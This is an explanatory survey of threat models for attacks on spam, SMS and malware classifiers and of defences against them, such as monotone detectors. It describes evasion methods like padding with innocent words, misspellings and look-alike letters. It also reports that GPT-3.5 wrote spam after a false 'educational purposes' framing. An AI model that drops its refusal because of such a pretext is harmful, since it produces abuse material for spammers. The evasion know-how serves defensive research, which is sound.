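# Threat models for adversarial robustness in spam filtering, malware detection and other application domains

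## Who attacks a classifier, and what they can change

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. Email providers use classifiers to keep spam out of inboxes, antivirus companies to find malicious programs (malware), and banks to decide on payments and loans. Most of these classifiers are built with machine learning, in which a training algorithm derives the rule from examples that people have labelled. Somebody usually loses when such a classifier decides correctly, and so has a reason to make it err. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep deciding correctly when such people choose or alter its inputs.

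No classifier withstands every possible change to its input, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Much of the research took its threat model from image recognition, where it fits reasonably well. Spammers, virus writers and loan applicants want classifiers to make different errors and have different ways to cause them.

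### From an item to a decision

A detector that inspects Android apps, for example, first turns each app into a list of measurements, called features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes Drebin, a widely used extractor that collects text strings from the app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions its code calls. The detector usually keeps a fixed vocabulary of such strings, often 10,000 of them, and writes a 1 for each string that the app contains and a 0 for each that it lacks. A model f then combines these numbers into a single score, and the detector flags the app if the score reaches a threshold τ. In symbols, the detector flags an item z when f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, where φ is the extraction of features.

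Naive Bayes, for years the standard method in spam filters, is a very simple model. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to score a message. The weight is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in spam therefore adds about 2.3 to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail cancels it out. Spammers exploit this by padding advertisements with words that are more common in legitimate mail.

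A detector errs when it flags a harmless item (a false positive) or passes a harmful one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging makes it catch more harmful items but also flag more harmless ones, so the detection rate (the share of harmful items flagged) is informative only alongside the false positive rate. For example, *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier detector that caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

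Attacks differ in their timing and in what the attacker knows. In evasion, the attacker changes an input after training so that the detector passes a harmful item as harmless. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. The usual terms for the attacker's knowledge come from NIST (2025), the American standards institute. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings and its training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or only verdicts. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the model's design but not its trained parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the others. Black-box attackers are less limited than the name suggests, since NIST reports that recent methods typically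 need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker submits a file or an email, but the model receives a list of numbers, and this difference matters a great deal outside image recognition. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the real objects the problem space and the number lists the feature space. Someone who knows a model can often calculate which features to alter and by how much. With a picture, the attack is then nearly complete, because the features are the pixels and the attacker only has to save the altered picture. With a program, most of the work remains, because many different programs yield the same feature list and many feature lists match no program. The attacker has to search for a working program whose features come close to the ideal ones, and code added to produce one feature also introduces others.

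Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four things:

- which transformations the attacker can carry out (only additions, perhaps);
- which behaviour of the object must stay the same;
- whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspected it;
- whether the attack survives ordinary clean-up before the model runs.

The clean-up condition rules out some attacks that otherwise seem strong. One well-known method evaded an Android detector by adding entries to the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a routine check for unused permissions would remove such entries.

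### The usual threat model for images

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed proposed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, though few stated them. The attacker receives a random image x with its correct label y and may add a change δ to the pixel values, as long as the size of δ stays within a limit ε. The attack succeeds if the model then gives a wrong label. In practice, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where L measures how badly the model does.

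The expression ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a measure of distance, and a change within the limit is a norm-bounded perturbation. The choice of p determines which changes count as large. With p = ∞ the limit applies to the biggest change in any single pixel, with p = 2 to the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and with p = 0 to the number of pixels that differ. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers still regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without examining the choice.

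The attacker may alter any pixel, but only slightly, and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label (or, in some versions, a particular one). The limit on changes is useful because a cat with imperceptibly altered pixels is still a cat, so researchers can score the model's answers automatically, without asking a person what each altered picture shows. The limit also gives everyone the same problem to work on.

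It is much weaker as an account of security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it, but they observe that a vandal could simply knock the sign over. Norms are also a poor proxy for human vision. Hardly anyone will notice if a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures the change is large by every norm.

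They also ran a small test on what was then the best defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits, which had resisted many attempts to break it within its own norm limit. They altered only the background, left each digit legible, and defeated the defence every time. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. The test shows that robustness under one threat model may give little protection under another. It does not show that the designers' work was wrong, since they had never promised robustness to changed backgrounds or added lines. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly dissented, adding that research on small changes can still be useful basic science with security applications to follow.

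### What happens to these assumptions in a program file

Suppose a criminal has written a Windows program that encrypts a victim's disk and demands a ransom, and a detector flags it. He wants a version that the detector won't flag.

An attacker can freely change only some parts of a malicious program. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, note that altering an arbitrary byte of an executable file will most likely change what the program does or stop it from running. But the Windows file format allows sections that the program never uses, and the attacker can write anything there. Fleshman and colleagues compare this to adding pixels outside the cropping frame of a photograph, where they are in the file but nobody sees them. The attacker can therefore add content easily. An attack that only adds content and leaves the harmful part in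 place is called an additive attack.

The attacker also doesn't need to keep the change small. The victim double-clicks an icon and never looks at the bytes, so modified malware loses little of its use to the attacker as the modification grows, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. But the attacker must preserve the encryption routine. A norm limit is wrong in both directions, since it allows a one-byte edit that breaks the program and rules out a megabyte of padding that leaves it working.

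A malware writer wants the detector to make one particular error, which is to label his program harmless. Fleshman and colleagues add that people who write harmless programs don't want them flagged, so hardly anyone tries to cause the opposite error. Because this evasion is one-directional, a designer can defend against it without also guarding against attempts to get harmless programs flagged. Some people do want a filter to reject legitimate content, such as a rival's, but ransomware writers do not.

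Security papers still use norm limits. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) sets the attacker's budget at ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with ε chosen so that the malware still works. It is hard to see what value of ε could ensure that, since one wrong byte can break a program, and the paper lists working malware as a separate requirement. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests classifiers for phishing pages and network intrusions with five attacks that may raise or lower any feature. It acknowledges that a realistic test would separate the features an attacker controls from those determined by other features or by network protocols. Without that separation, a high success rate may include attacks that nobody could carry out.

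Limiting the size of an attacker's changes can make sense if the limit reflects a real constraint on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some spam research from their criticism because it had a realistic justification for capping the number of altered features. Their general advice was to start from attacks that people mount on real systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail, likewise recommends finding a deployed system first, then looking for an attack that does some specific harm.

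### Six questions to ask of any application

Gilmer and colleagues proposed defining a threat model by asking about the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and the order of moves. They also graded attackers by how constrained their input is, from having to be indistinguishable from a given original to being anything at all. Spammers and malware writers are near the unconstrained end, because they can submit anything that carries their payload. To compare applications, it helps to ask about honest users and the consequences of mistakes too, which makes six questions. Here they are with brief answers for a spam filter.

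1. Who gains from which error? The spammer gains when the filter passes his message. He gets nothing out of its blocking somebody else's letter, so his aim is not simply the reverse of the filter operator's, a feature that Dritsoula (2017) built into a later mathematical model of such contests.

2. What do honest users want, and do they adapt to the classifier? They want their mail to arrive, and most of them write it without a thought for the filter. Loan applicants, who try to look creditworthy, are another matter.

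3. What can the attacker change, and in which direction? A spammer composes the entire message, so in principle he can change everything. Adding words is easiest. He can also misspell the words that give him away, or put his text into a picture that he has built from scratch.

4. What must survive the change? The reader must still understand the offer and be tempted by it. For malware the answer would be working code, and for a loan application it would be a fact about a person, such as an income.

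5. What does each error cost? One spam message in the inbox is a nuisance. A job offer in the spam folder may be a disaster, so filter designers accept a good many false negatives to avoid a single false positive.

6. How freely can the attacker test? Very freely. He can open an account with the same provider, send himself drafts and see where they land. Even without that he can practise on a copy: NIST records that researchers got past the commercial email filter of the company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it.

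The order of moves affects all six answers. If the spammer commits first, the defender can collect the spammer's messages and train on them, which is a considerable advantage. The spammer has the advantage when he can experiment while the filter stays fixed. Real spam filtering alternates between these two situations.

### Classification as a game

The idea of expressing such answers as numbers predates the image research. NIST traces evasion attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and then to 2004, when researchers showed how to fool the simple spam filters of the day. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), one of the papers from that year, treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with gains and losses. In its main experiments, the adversary gained 20 points for every spam message that got through and lost one point for every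 word he added, so he would add at most 20 words. The filter gained a point for each correct decision and lost a point for each spam message it passed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocked. The adversary therefore looks for the set of changes that pushes the score below the threshold while losing him the fewest points. When he can only add words, he starts with the available word that lowers the score most, then adds the next most effective, and so on.

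Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. With the 10-point penalty, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages when nobody attacked and all 481 once the adversary began to add words. They then built a filter that expects the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the adversary would have disguised to look like this one, and counts their probabilities toward classifying the message as spam. Under attack, that filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. This result assumes that each player knows the other's costs and that the filter knows the adversary's strategy, which Dalvi and colleagues call unlikely in practice. When they let both sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never settled. Innocent words became common in spam and stopped helping the spammer, who dropped them, and a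 round later they looked innocent again.

### Monotone classifiers, and why direction matters

In the word-adding game words can appear in a message and never disappear from it. For a situation of that kind there is a defence that does not depend on guessing the attacker's costs. A monotone classifier is one whose score for "harmful" never falls when any feature rises. Write x ≤ x' if every feature of x is at most as large as the same feature of x', that is, xᵢ ≤ x'ᵢ for each i. The classifier f is monotone if

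x ≤ x' implies f(x) ≤ f(x').

Suppose a monotone detector flags an item with features x, and the attacker can only raise features. Any change he makes produces some x' with x ≤ x', so the score cannot fall and the detector still flags the item. This holds however many words he adds, and even if he has read the model's code. Naive Bayes is not monotone because it has negative weights, so adding the word that subtracts 2.3 lowers the score. Without negative weights, the sum would be monotone.

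A monotone detector with this guarantee cannot count signs of innocence in an item's favour. Such signs are often informative, so the detector tends to catch less when nobody attacks. Incer and colleagues, who trained monotone malware detectors, call this loss the cost of security.

The formula gives no guarantee against an attacker who can lower a feature. In a photograph he can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it, so he can move from any x in every direction, and monotonicity gives no protection. Spam is an intermediate case. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a version of their game in which the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, which removes incriminating words as well as adding neutral ones. With the same 10-point penalty, this got 408 of the 481 spam messages past naive Bayes. A monotone filter could also lower its score for each word removed.

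A designer has to decide the direction for each feature separately. Incer and colleagues give the example of digital signatures, which software companies use to vouch for their programs. Any attacker can remove a signature from a file, but hardly any can get a trusted company to sign malware. Because attackers can easily change this feature in only one direction, a monotone detector can use it as long as the designer encodes it in the right direction. Incer and colleagues discarded features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts.

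Adding to a file can also lower a feature's value. Some malware detectors record what share of a program's readable text each byte value makes up. An attacker who cannot delete text can still lower a byte value's share by adding text that doesn't contain it. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotone classifier resists a given set of transformations if those transformations can never lower a feature's value, and they advise designers to avoid features like these shares.

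## Email and SMS spam: adding innocent words

Spammers profit by sending many messages. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, cite an estimate that a spammer with a $50 product could make $25,000 even if only one recipient in 100,000 buys it. If the whole price is profit, that takes 500 buyers and 50 million messages. A spammer working on this scale wants a change that is easy to apply to every message and gets a good share of them through the filter, and doesn't care whether any particular message arrives.

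Losing a real message is usually worse than receiving one more advertisement, so the filter's operator sets the threshold high enough to let nearly all real mail through. A higher threshold helps the spammer because he doesn't have to lower his message's score as much.

### A filter with four words

A hypothetical filter scores messages on only four words. Its weights are +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "claim", −1.2 for "meeting" and −1.0 for "attached", and it flags any message that scores 2.0 or more. The spam message "claim prize" scores 3.5, so the filter flags it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "attached", the score falls to 3.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.3, and the message reaches the inbox with its offer intact.

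In a good word attack, spammers add good words, which are words more typical of legitimate mail than of spam. They usually put them in a block at the beginning or end of the message, where the added words don't interrupt the advertisement. Spammers can't see the many thousands of weights in a real filter, so they have to find out which words are good.

### How many words a spammer needs

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how hard it is to get spam past a filter by adding innocent words. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up one weight per word, but the maximum entropy filter chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both flagged 10% of legitimate mail as spam, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed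 partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters were easier to attack.

To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when there was no attack, but it gave some good words very negative weights. The most negative was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could provide almost two thirds of the score reduction needed to get the median blocked message through.

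In a passive attack, the spammer guesses the good words without any feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message more likely to look like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better. With words from Reuters news articles, 112 were enough against naive Bayes, and with words from Usenet discussion groups, 149 were enough against the maximum entropy filter. But the spammer would have needed some luck in choosing his source, because he would have needed 735 of the Reuters words against the maximum entropy filter.

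In an active attack, he has an account behind the filter and can send himself test messages. He starts with a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time until the verdict changes. This gives him a message that the filter only just flags. He then adds each word in the dictionary to that message in turn, and any word that gets it through is a good word. With more test messages he can also rank the good words, by checking which of them outweigh a given spam word. Lowd and Meek compared the attacks by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets:

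| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

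They also considered several defences. An operator could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can work the words into plausible sentences. The operator could make the filter answer inconsistently, but the spammer can repeat the tests and average the answers. The deliberate errors would also affect legitimate mail. Training the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

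The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. In their test, the spammer added words chosen at random from a list of 1,000 good ones until his message passed, and gave up after 100 words. This reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on how he had compiled the list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99%. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, including spam padded in the same way. Both went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same list. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. In the simulated contest that Dalvi and colleagues ran a year earlier, neither side gained a lasting lead.

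### Forbidding negative weights

Suppose the operator retrains the four-word filter so that no weight can be negative. "Prize" now gets a weight of 1.6, "claim" gets 1.1, and the other two words get 0. The message "claim prize" scores 2.7, whatever other words the spammer adds.

A legitimate note to colleagues also scores 2.7: "Claim your raffle prize after the meeting, list of winners attached." The old filter scored it 1.3 and delivered it, but the new one flags it. Raising the threshold above 2.7 would let the note through, but also the spam, because the two messages have the same score without the negative weights.

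Fleshman and colleagues give the general rule. Let xᵢ be 1 if a message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, let wᵢ be the weight of that word, and let b be a constant, called the bias. A linear filter flags the message when

w·x + b ≥ 0, where w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

If every wᵢ is at least 0, w·x is never negative. The bias b must therefore be negative, or the filter would flag every message. With b < 0, the filter flags a message when w·x ≥ |b|. In the example, |b| is 2.0.

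Now let the spammer add words, which changes x into some x' with x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i. The score changes by

w·x' − w·x = Σ wᵢ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ).

No term in this sum is negative, so the filter is monotone and a flagged message stays flagged.

The constraint is easy to apply because the algorithm only has to reset negative weights to zero after each adjustment during training. Legitimate mail still influences the result because it helps determine the bias, which sets how much evidence is required to classify a message as spam.

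Fleshman and colleagues tested this on two public collections of email, TREC 2006 with 37,822 messages and TREC 2007 with 75,419, of which about two thirds are spam. Their filters recorded which of the 10,000 most common words each message contained. The attacker knew all the weights and added the words with the most negative weights. Seven added words got every spam message in the 2006 collection past the ordinary filters, and four were enough in the 2007 collection. The non-negative filters were immune to the attack, but when nobody attacked they were less accurate than the ordinary filters, scoring 82.6% instead of 96.5% on the 2006 mail and 93.6% instead of 99.7% on the 2007 mail.

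Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, which matter very differently here. The paper also reports precision (the share of flagged messages that really are spam) and the detection rate. From these one can estimate both errors, assuming that the test mail had the same mix as the whole collection:

| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 0.7% | about 5% |
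| 2006, non-negative | 18% | about 15% |
| 2007, ordinary | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| 2007, non-negative | 6% | about 7% |

Fleshman and colleagues defend the loss of accuracy in their malware detectors by arguing that it consists mostly of missed malware, which is more tolerable in security products than false alarms. That argument doesn't apply to their spam results, where both kinds of error rose. Their spam filter blocks one in fourteen legitimate messages, and few people would stay with an email provider that did so. The operator could raise the threshold to protect legitimate mail, but the filter would then miss even more spam.

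### Judging a message by its worst part

Jorgensen and colleagues looked for a way to keep using good words as evidence while limiting the harm they can do. They divide each message into parts and treat it as spam if at least one part is spam. If part j is spam with probability pⱼ, then

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The method is called multiple-instance learning because the training algorithm receives labels for whole messages and must infer which parts they apply to.

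The result depends heavily on how the message is divided. The simplest of the four methods tried cuts it in half. Another groups its words by whether they are typical of spam, neutral, or typical of legitimate mail. The other two divide the message by comparing it with the average spam message and the average legitimate one.

They tested these filters on 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection, training on about 3,300 messages at a time and testing on the next 3,300. They padded half of the spam with up to 500 good words and kept precision at 90%. The detection rate of an ordinary naive Bayes filter fell from 98.4% to 50.0%. Half of the spam had no padding, so roughly all of the padded messages got through. The rate for the filter that sorted words into groups fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. The rate for the one that cut messages in half dropped to 67.3%, and to 50.6% when the good words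 were scattered through the text.

Sorting works because it puts the added good words in a separate group from the spam words. By the formula, good words can lower the probability of spam towards that of the group of spam words but not below it, so the filter is not immune. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the training data and added every good word that the filter used. The sorting filter then caught 74.3% of spam with a precision of 77.2%, while ordinary logistic regression caught 5.7%. They still considered the sorting filter defeated for practical purposes.

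Jorgensen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression filter on spam words only, which is close to what a non-negative constraint achieves. Good words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative filter caught 82.0% of spam in the same collection, but it used 10,000 words rather than 500, so the constraint itself may explain little of the difference.

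A filter can appear robust in such tests because it ignores the part of the message where the good words were added. In another experiment, they attacked a filter that compresses each message with a model of spam and a model of legitimate mail, and chooses the model that compresses it better. The filter held up fairly well at first, but it used only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the good words came at the end. When they let it use 10,000 bytes, its detection rate under attack fell to 62.7%.

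### Replacing words instead of adding them

Spammers already had other methods in 2005. Lowd and Meek mention "vi@gra", a misspelling that people understand and a filter may not recognise. In the four-word example, "cla1m pr1ze" scores 0 with either set of weights. The non-negative filter offers no protection here because the misspellings remove the words that raised the message's score.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, model a spammer who can make such substitutions. He has an ideal message x_A, the one he would send if there were no filter. In one version of the model, he looks for the message x' that minimises

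f(x') + c(x', x_A),

where f is the filter's score and c is what it costs him to depart from his ideal message. If the filter would flag even the best x', he sends the original. Earlier models mostly measured c by counting changes. Swapping one word for another then counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, even if the reader hardly notices. Li and Vorobeychik use a cost that takes account of words with equivalent meanings or spellings. In one experiment on emails from the energy company Enron, they treated words as equivalent if they differed by at most two letters, then three, then four. The errors of all the standard classifiers they tried rose considerably, and they rose further as the groups of equivalent words grew.

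Li and Vorobeychik's defence is a systematic form of retraining. The operator trains a filter, calculates how each spammer in the training data would best evade it, adds those disguised messages to the data as spam, and trains again. The operator repeats this until the calculation yields no new messages, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. They prove that, if attackers behave as the model assumes, the filter's loss (a measure of how badly it does) on the attacked training messages is then no greater than its final training loss.

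Unlike ordinary retraining, this approach doesn't require the operator to wait for new spam and pay people to label it while spammers are already changing their methods. It can also handle substitutions, which a non-negative filter can't. However, its guarantee is weaker, because it limits the loss on the training messages without ensuring that the filter flags any particular message. The guarantee also depends on the operator calculating the spammer's best response correctly, although Li and Vorobeychik report that the method still worked well with a somewhat mistaken model of the attacker.

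### How current filters do

Many newer filters are neural networks, in which the effect of a word can depend on the words around it. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained five such filters and adapted a sixth from an existing language model. Without an attack, the filters were 97.2% to 99.1% accurate on about 34,000 Enron and spam emails.

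To choose which words to attack, they ran each word alone through one of the filters and recorded its predicted probability of being spam. They then altered 3% of the words in the collection. Replacing these words with a marker for an unknown word, which is roughly the input a filter receives for a new misspelling, reduced that filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 55.4%. The accuracy of a second filter, of a different design, fell from 98.9% to 88.8%. Adding random letters instead reduced the two filters' accuracy to 64.4% and 77.1%. Synonyms had little effect, with accuracy at 96.3% and 97.1%, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

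These accuracy figures don't measure how much spam would get through, because they combine results for spam and legitimate email, and Hotoğlu and colleagues altered both to make each look more like the other. Few legitimate senders would disguise a message as spam. In some attacks the researchers also deleted words, and an advertisement may no longer work without the words that most strongly mark it as spam. The results still show that neural networks can depend on a small number of words nearly as much as the older filters did.

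Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, come closer to what users experience by testing text-message filters that people can download or buy. The filters included eleven freely available models, three phone apps and three online services, and were tested on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. For the apps, the researchers sent real text messages from a new SIM card with no history, so the apps had to judge the content alone.

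| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate free model | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Mezo (app) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SpamHunter (service) | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| OOPSpam (service) | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| Plino (service) | 16.6% | 65.0% |

Several of these filters perform poorly even without an attack. This is more understandable for the online services, whose makers designed them for email or general text. But an app that misses a quarter of the spam and flags one in eight legitimate messages is a poor starting point for any defence.

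Salman and colleagues then disguised 300 spam messages with visible changes, such as a space inside a suspicious word, and invisible ones, such as characters that take up no room on the screen or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. They tested whether the invisible changes survived delivery to both an Android phone and an iPhone, and dropped a text-direction trick from their threat model because it did not. The three apps had detected 79% to 90% of the original messages. They detected 47% to 55% of the messages with spaces inside words and 40% to 43% of those with look-alike letters.

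Some of the free models seemed to do even worse, with one falling from 99.7% to 17.6%. The 99.7% is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which the same model caught only 68.2% of spam, so the results for the apps are probably more reliable.

A real spammer also faces obstacles that this experiment deliberately excluded. Network operators check where messages come from and how many arrive, and some apps keep lists of suspicious numbers and links. A spammer who has to send 50 million messages will find it harder to evade these checks than to evade a filter that looks only at words.

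The researchers also trained their own filters. The best one classified 99.3% of ordinary messages correctly and still caught 94.1% of spam with spaces inserted, but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike letters. Adversarial training, which adds attacked messages to the training data, helped against attacks similar to those included, but helped much less against look-alike letters when the training had not covered them. The researchers got better results by combining several different filters and flagging a message if any one of them did. This rule, which Jorgensen and colleagues applied to the parts of a message, raises more false alarms. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend different settings for bank messages and passcodes than for traffic with a lot of marketing.

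An operator might deal with look-alike letters more easily by converting them to ordinary ones before the filter runs. The delivery test shows that phone networks leave such letters unchanged, but it does not show that the letters would remain after this conversion.

### When a language model rewrites the message

None of the attacks on text messages added innocent words. A spammer can go further by having a language model rewrite the whole message from scratch, so it is unclear whether the additive threat model is still useful for spam.

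Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into sentences. This would still be an additive attack. The innocent prose would defeat a search for word lists, but the advertisement would be unchanged, so a non-negative filter would still flag it. The proof about added words doesn't apply if the spammer rewrites the advertisement. "Your name came up in our draw, reply to collect" makes the same offer as "claim prize" but scores 0 because it contains none of the four words in the example. Fleshman and colleagues expressly left such messages out of their threat model.

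They argued that non-negative weights were still worth having because they force the spammer to give up his easiest method and put more work into each message. This argument was reasonable in 2018 but is weaker now that a program can do the work. Hotoğlu and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to write spam for their tests. It refused a plain request but complied when they said the emails were for educational purposes.

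Some evidence suggests that rewording alone is not enough to evade spam filters. Synonyms did much less damage than misspellings in Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests, and the three phone apps still detected between 69% and 73% of spam when words were replaced with related ones. The best filter that Salman and colleagues trained also caught 910 of 913 fraudulent text messages from a separate collection published in 2024, including some unlike anything in its training data. But nobody had written those messages to get past that filter, and the synonym attacks changed words one by one, whereas a language model can change the whole pitch. A spammer with a test account can also keep requesting new versions from the model until one gets through the filter.

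The additive model, in which a spammer can only add words, is too narrow to support a claim that a spam filter is secure. Misspellings had made it too narrow long before language models did. It is still useful as a minimum test, because a filter that fails when someone adds seven words is unlikely to withstand a spammer who can rewrite the whole message. The model also still fits the parts of a message that the spammer can't reword, such as the link or phone number the victim needs in order to respond. He can get a new link or number, but that is harder than writing a new sentence. A rule that no amount of friendly text can offset a known fraudulent link would therefore remain useful however well the rest of the message was written.

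## Windows malware: detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Malware writers can borrow the spammer's trick of adding innocent words, because program files contain text too, such as menu labels and error messages. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber used it against CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They had noticed that the product strongly favoured a certain computer game, so they appended strings of text from the game's main program file to malicious files, most of which then passed as harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they reported success with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

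CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, reports in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that Cylance measured a lower success rate of 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, also denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it defeated only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. CERT/CC thought that attackers would need little effort at either success rate, because they would only have to append text to their malware rather than rewrite it.

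The bias towards the game probably began as an attempt to avoid false positives. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files. Games often cause trouble for antivirus companies, as Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues explain in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. Game developers often compress or scramble their code, which makes it look like malware, so a detector either favours games or flags many of them by mistake.

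BlackBerry added tampering checks to the product, adjusted its model to detect when certain features outweigh the rest, and removed the features that attackers could manipulate most easily. CERT/CC expected that attackers could still deceive the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this expectation mainly on experience with neural networks for images, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

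Incer and colleagues had published a more thorough version of BlackBerry's third measure a year earlier. They examined the features of a malware detector, worked out how an attacker could change them, and trained a monotone detector on the features that passed this analysis. If their analysis is right, no amount of text added from a game will get a flagged file past such a detector.

### Sorting features by the direction of easy change

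Incer and colleagues started with an existing detector that used about 200,000 features in 13 categories. The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what they do. Each feature is true or false, such as whether the program imports a given library function.

For each category, Incer and colleagues asked which changes an attacker could make cheaply and without risking damage to the malware. They distinguished four kinds of feature:

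- Some features are hard to change in either direction, so a detector can use them safely.
- Others are easy to change only from false to true. A program can import a function it never uses, but it can't easily do without one it needs. These features are safe if "true" can never lower the score.
- A third kind, such as a trusted company's signature, is easy to change only from true to false, so the designer has to reverse it.
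- The last kind is easy to change both ways. Some malware marks an infected computer with a named object called a mutex, to avoid infecting it twice, and the attacker can choose any name. Incer and colleagues discarded these features.

They kept seven categories in full and part of an eighth: signatures, packers, static imports, dynamic imports, file operations, processes, changes to the Windows registry, and some results from other detection tools. They dropped mutexes, network addresses, metadata in the file's header, properties such as the hashes of its sections, and sequences of calls to Windows functions, which an attacker can break up by inserting calls that do nothing. About 100,000 features remained.

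Several of these features became monotone only after conversion. For signatures, Incer and colleagues created one feature per trusted company and set it to 1 if the program lacked that company's signature, so removing a signature raises the feature's value. They treated a company as trusted if it had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data and had passed a manual check. The list had to be short because anyone can create a new key and sign a file with it.

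They replaced counts with a series of thresholds. A program that opens 37 files has the features "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 4" and so on up to "at least 32", but not "at least 64". Opening more files can only add to this list. A feature for "between 32 and 63 files" would not have worked, because the attacker could switch it off by opening another 30.

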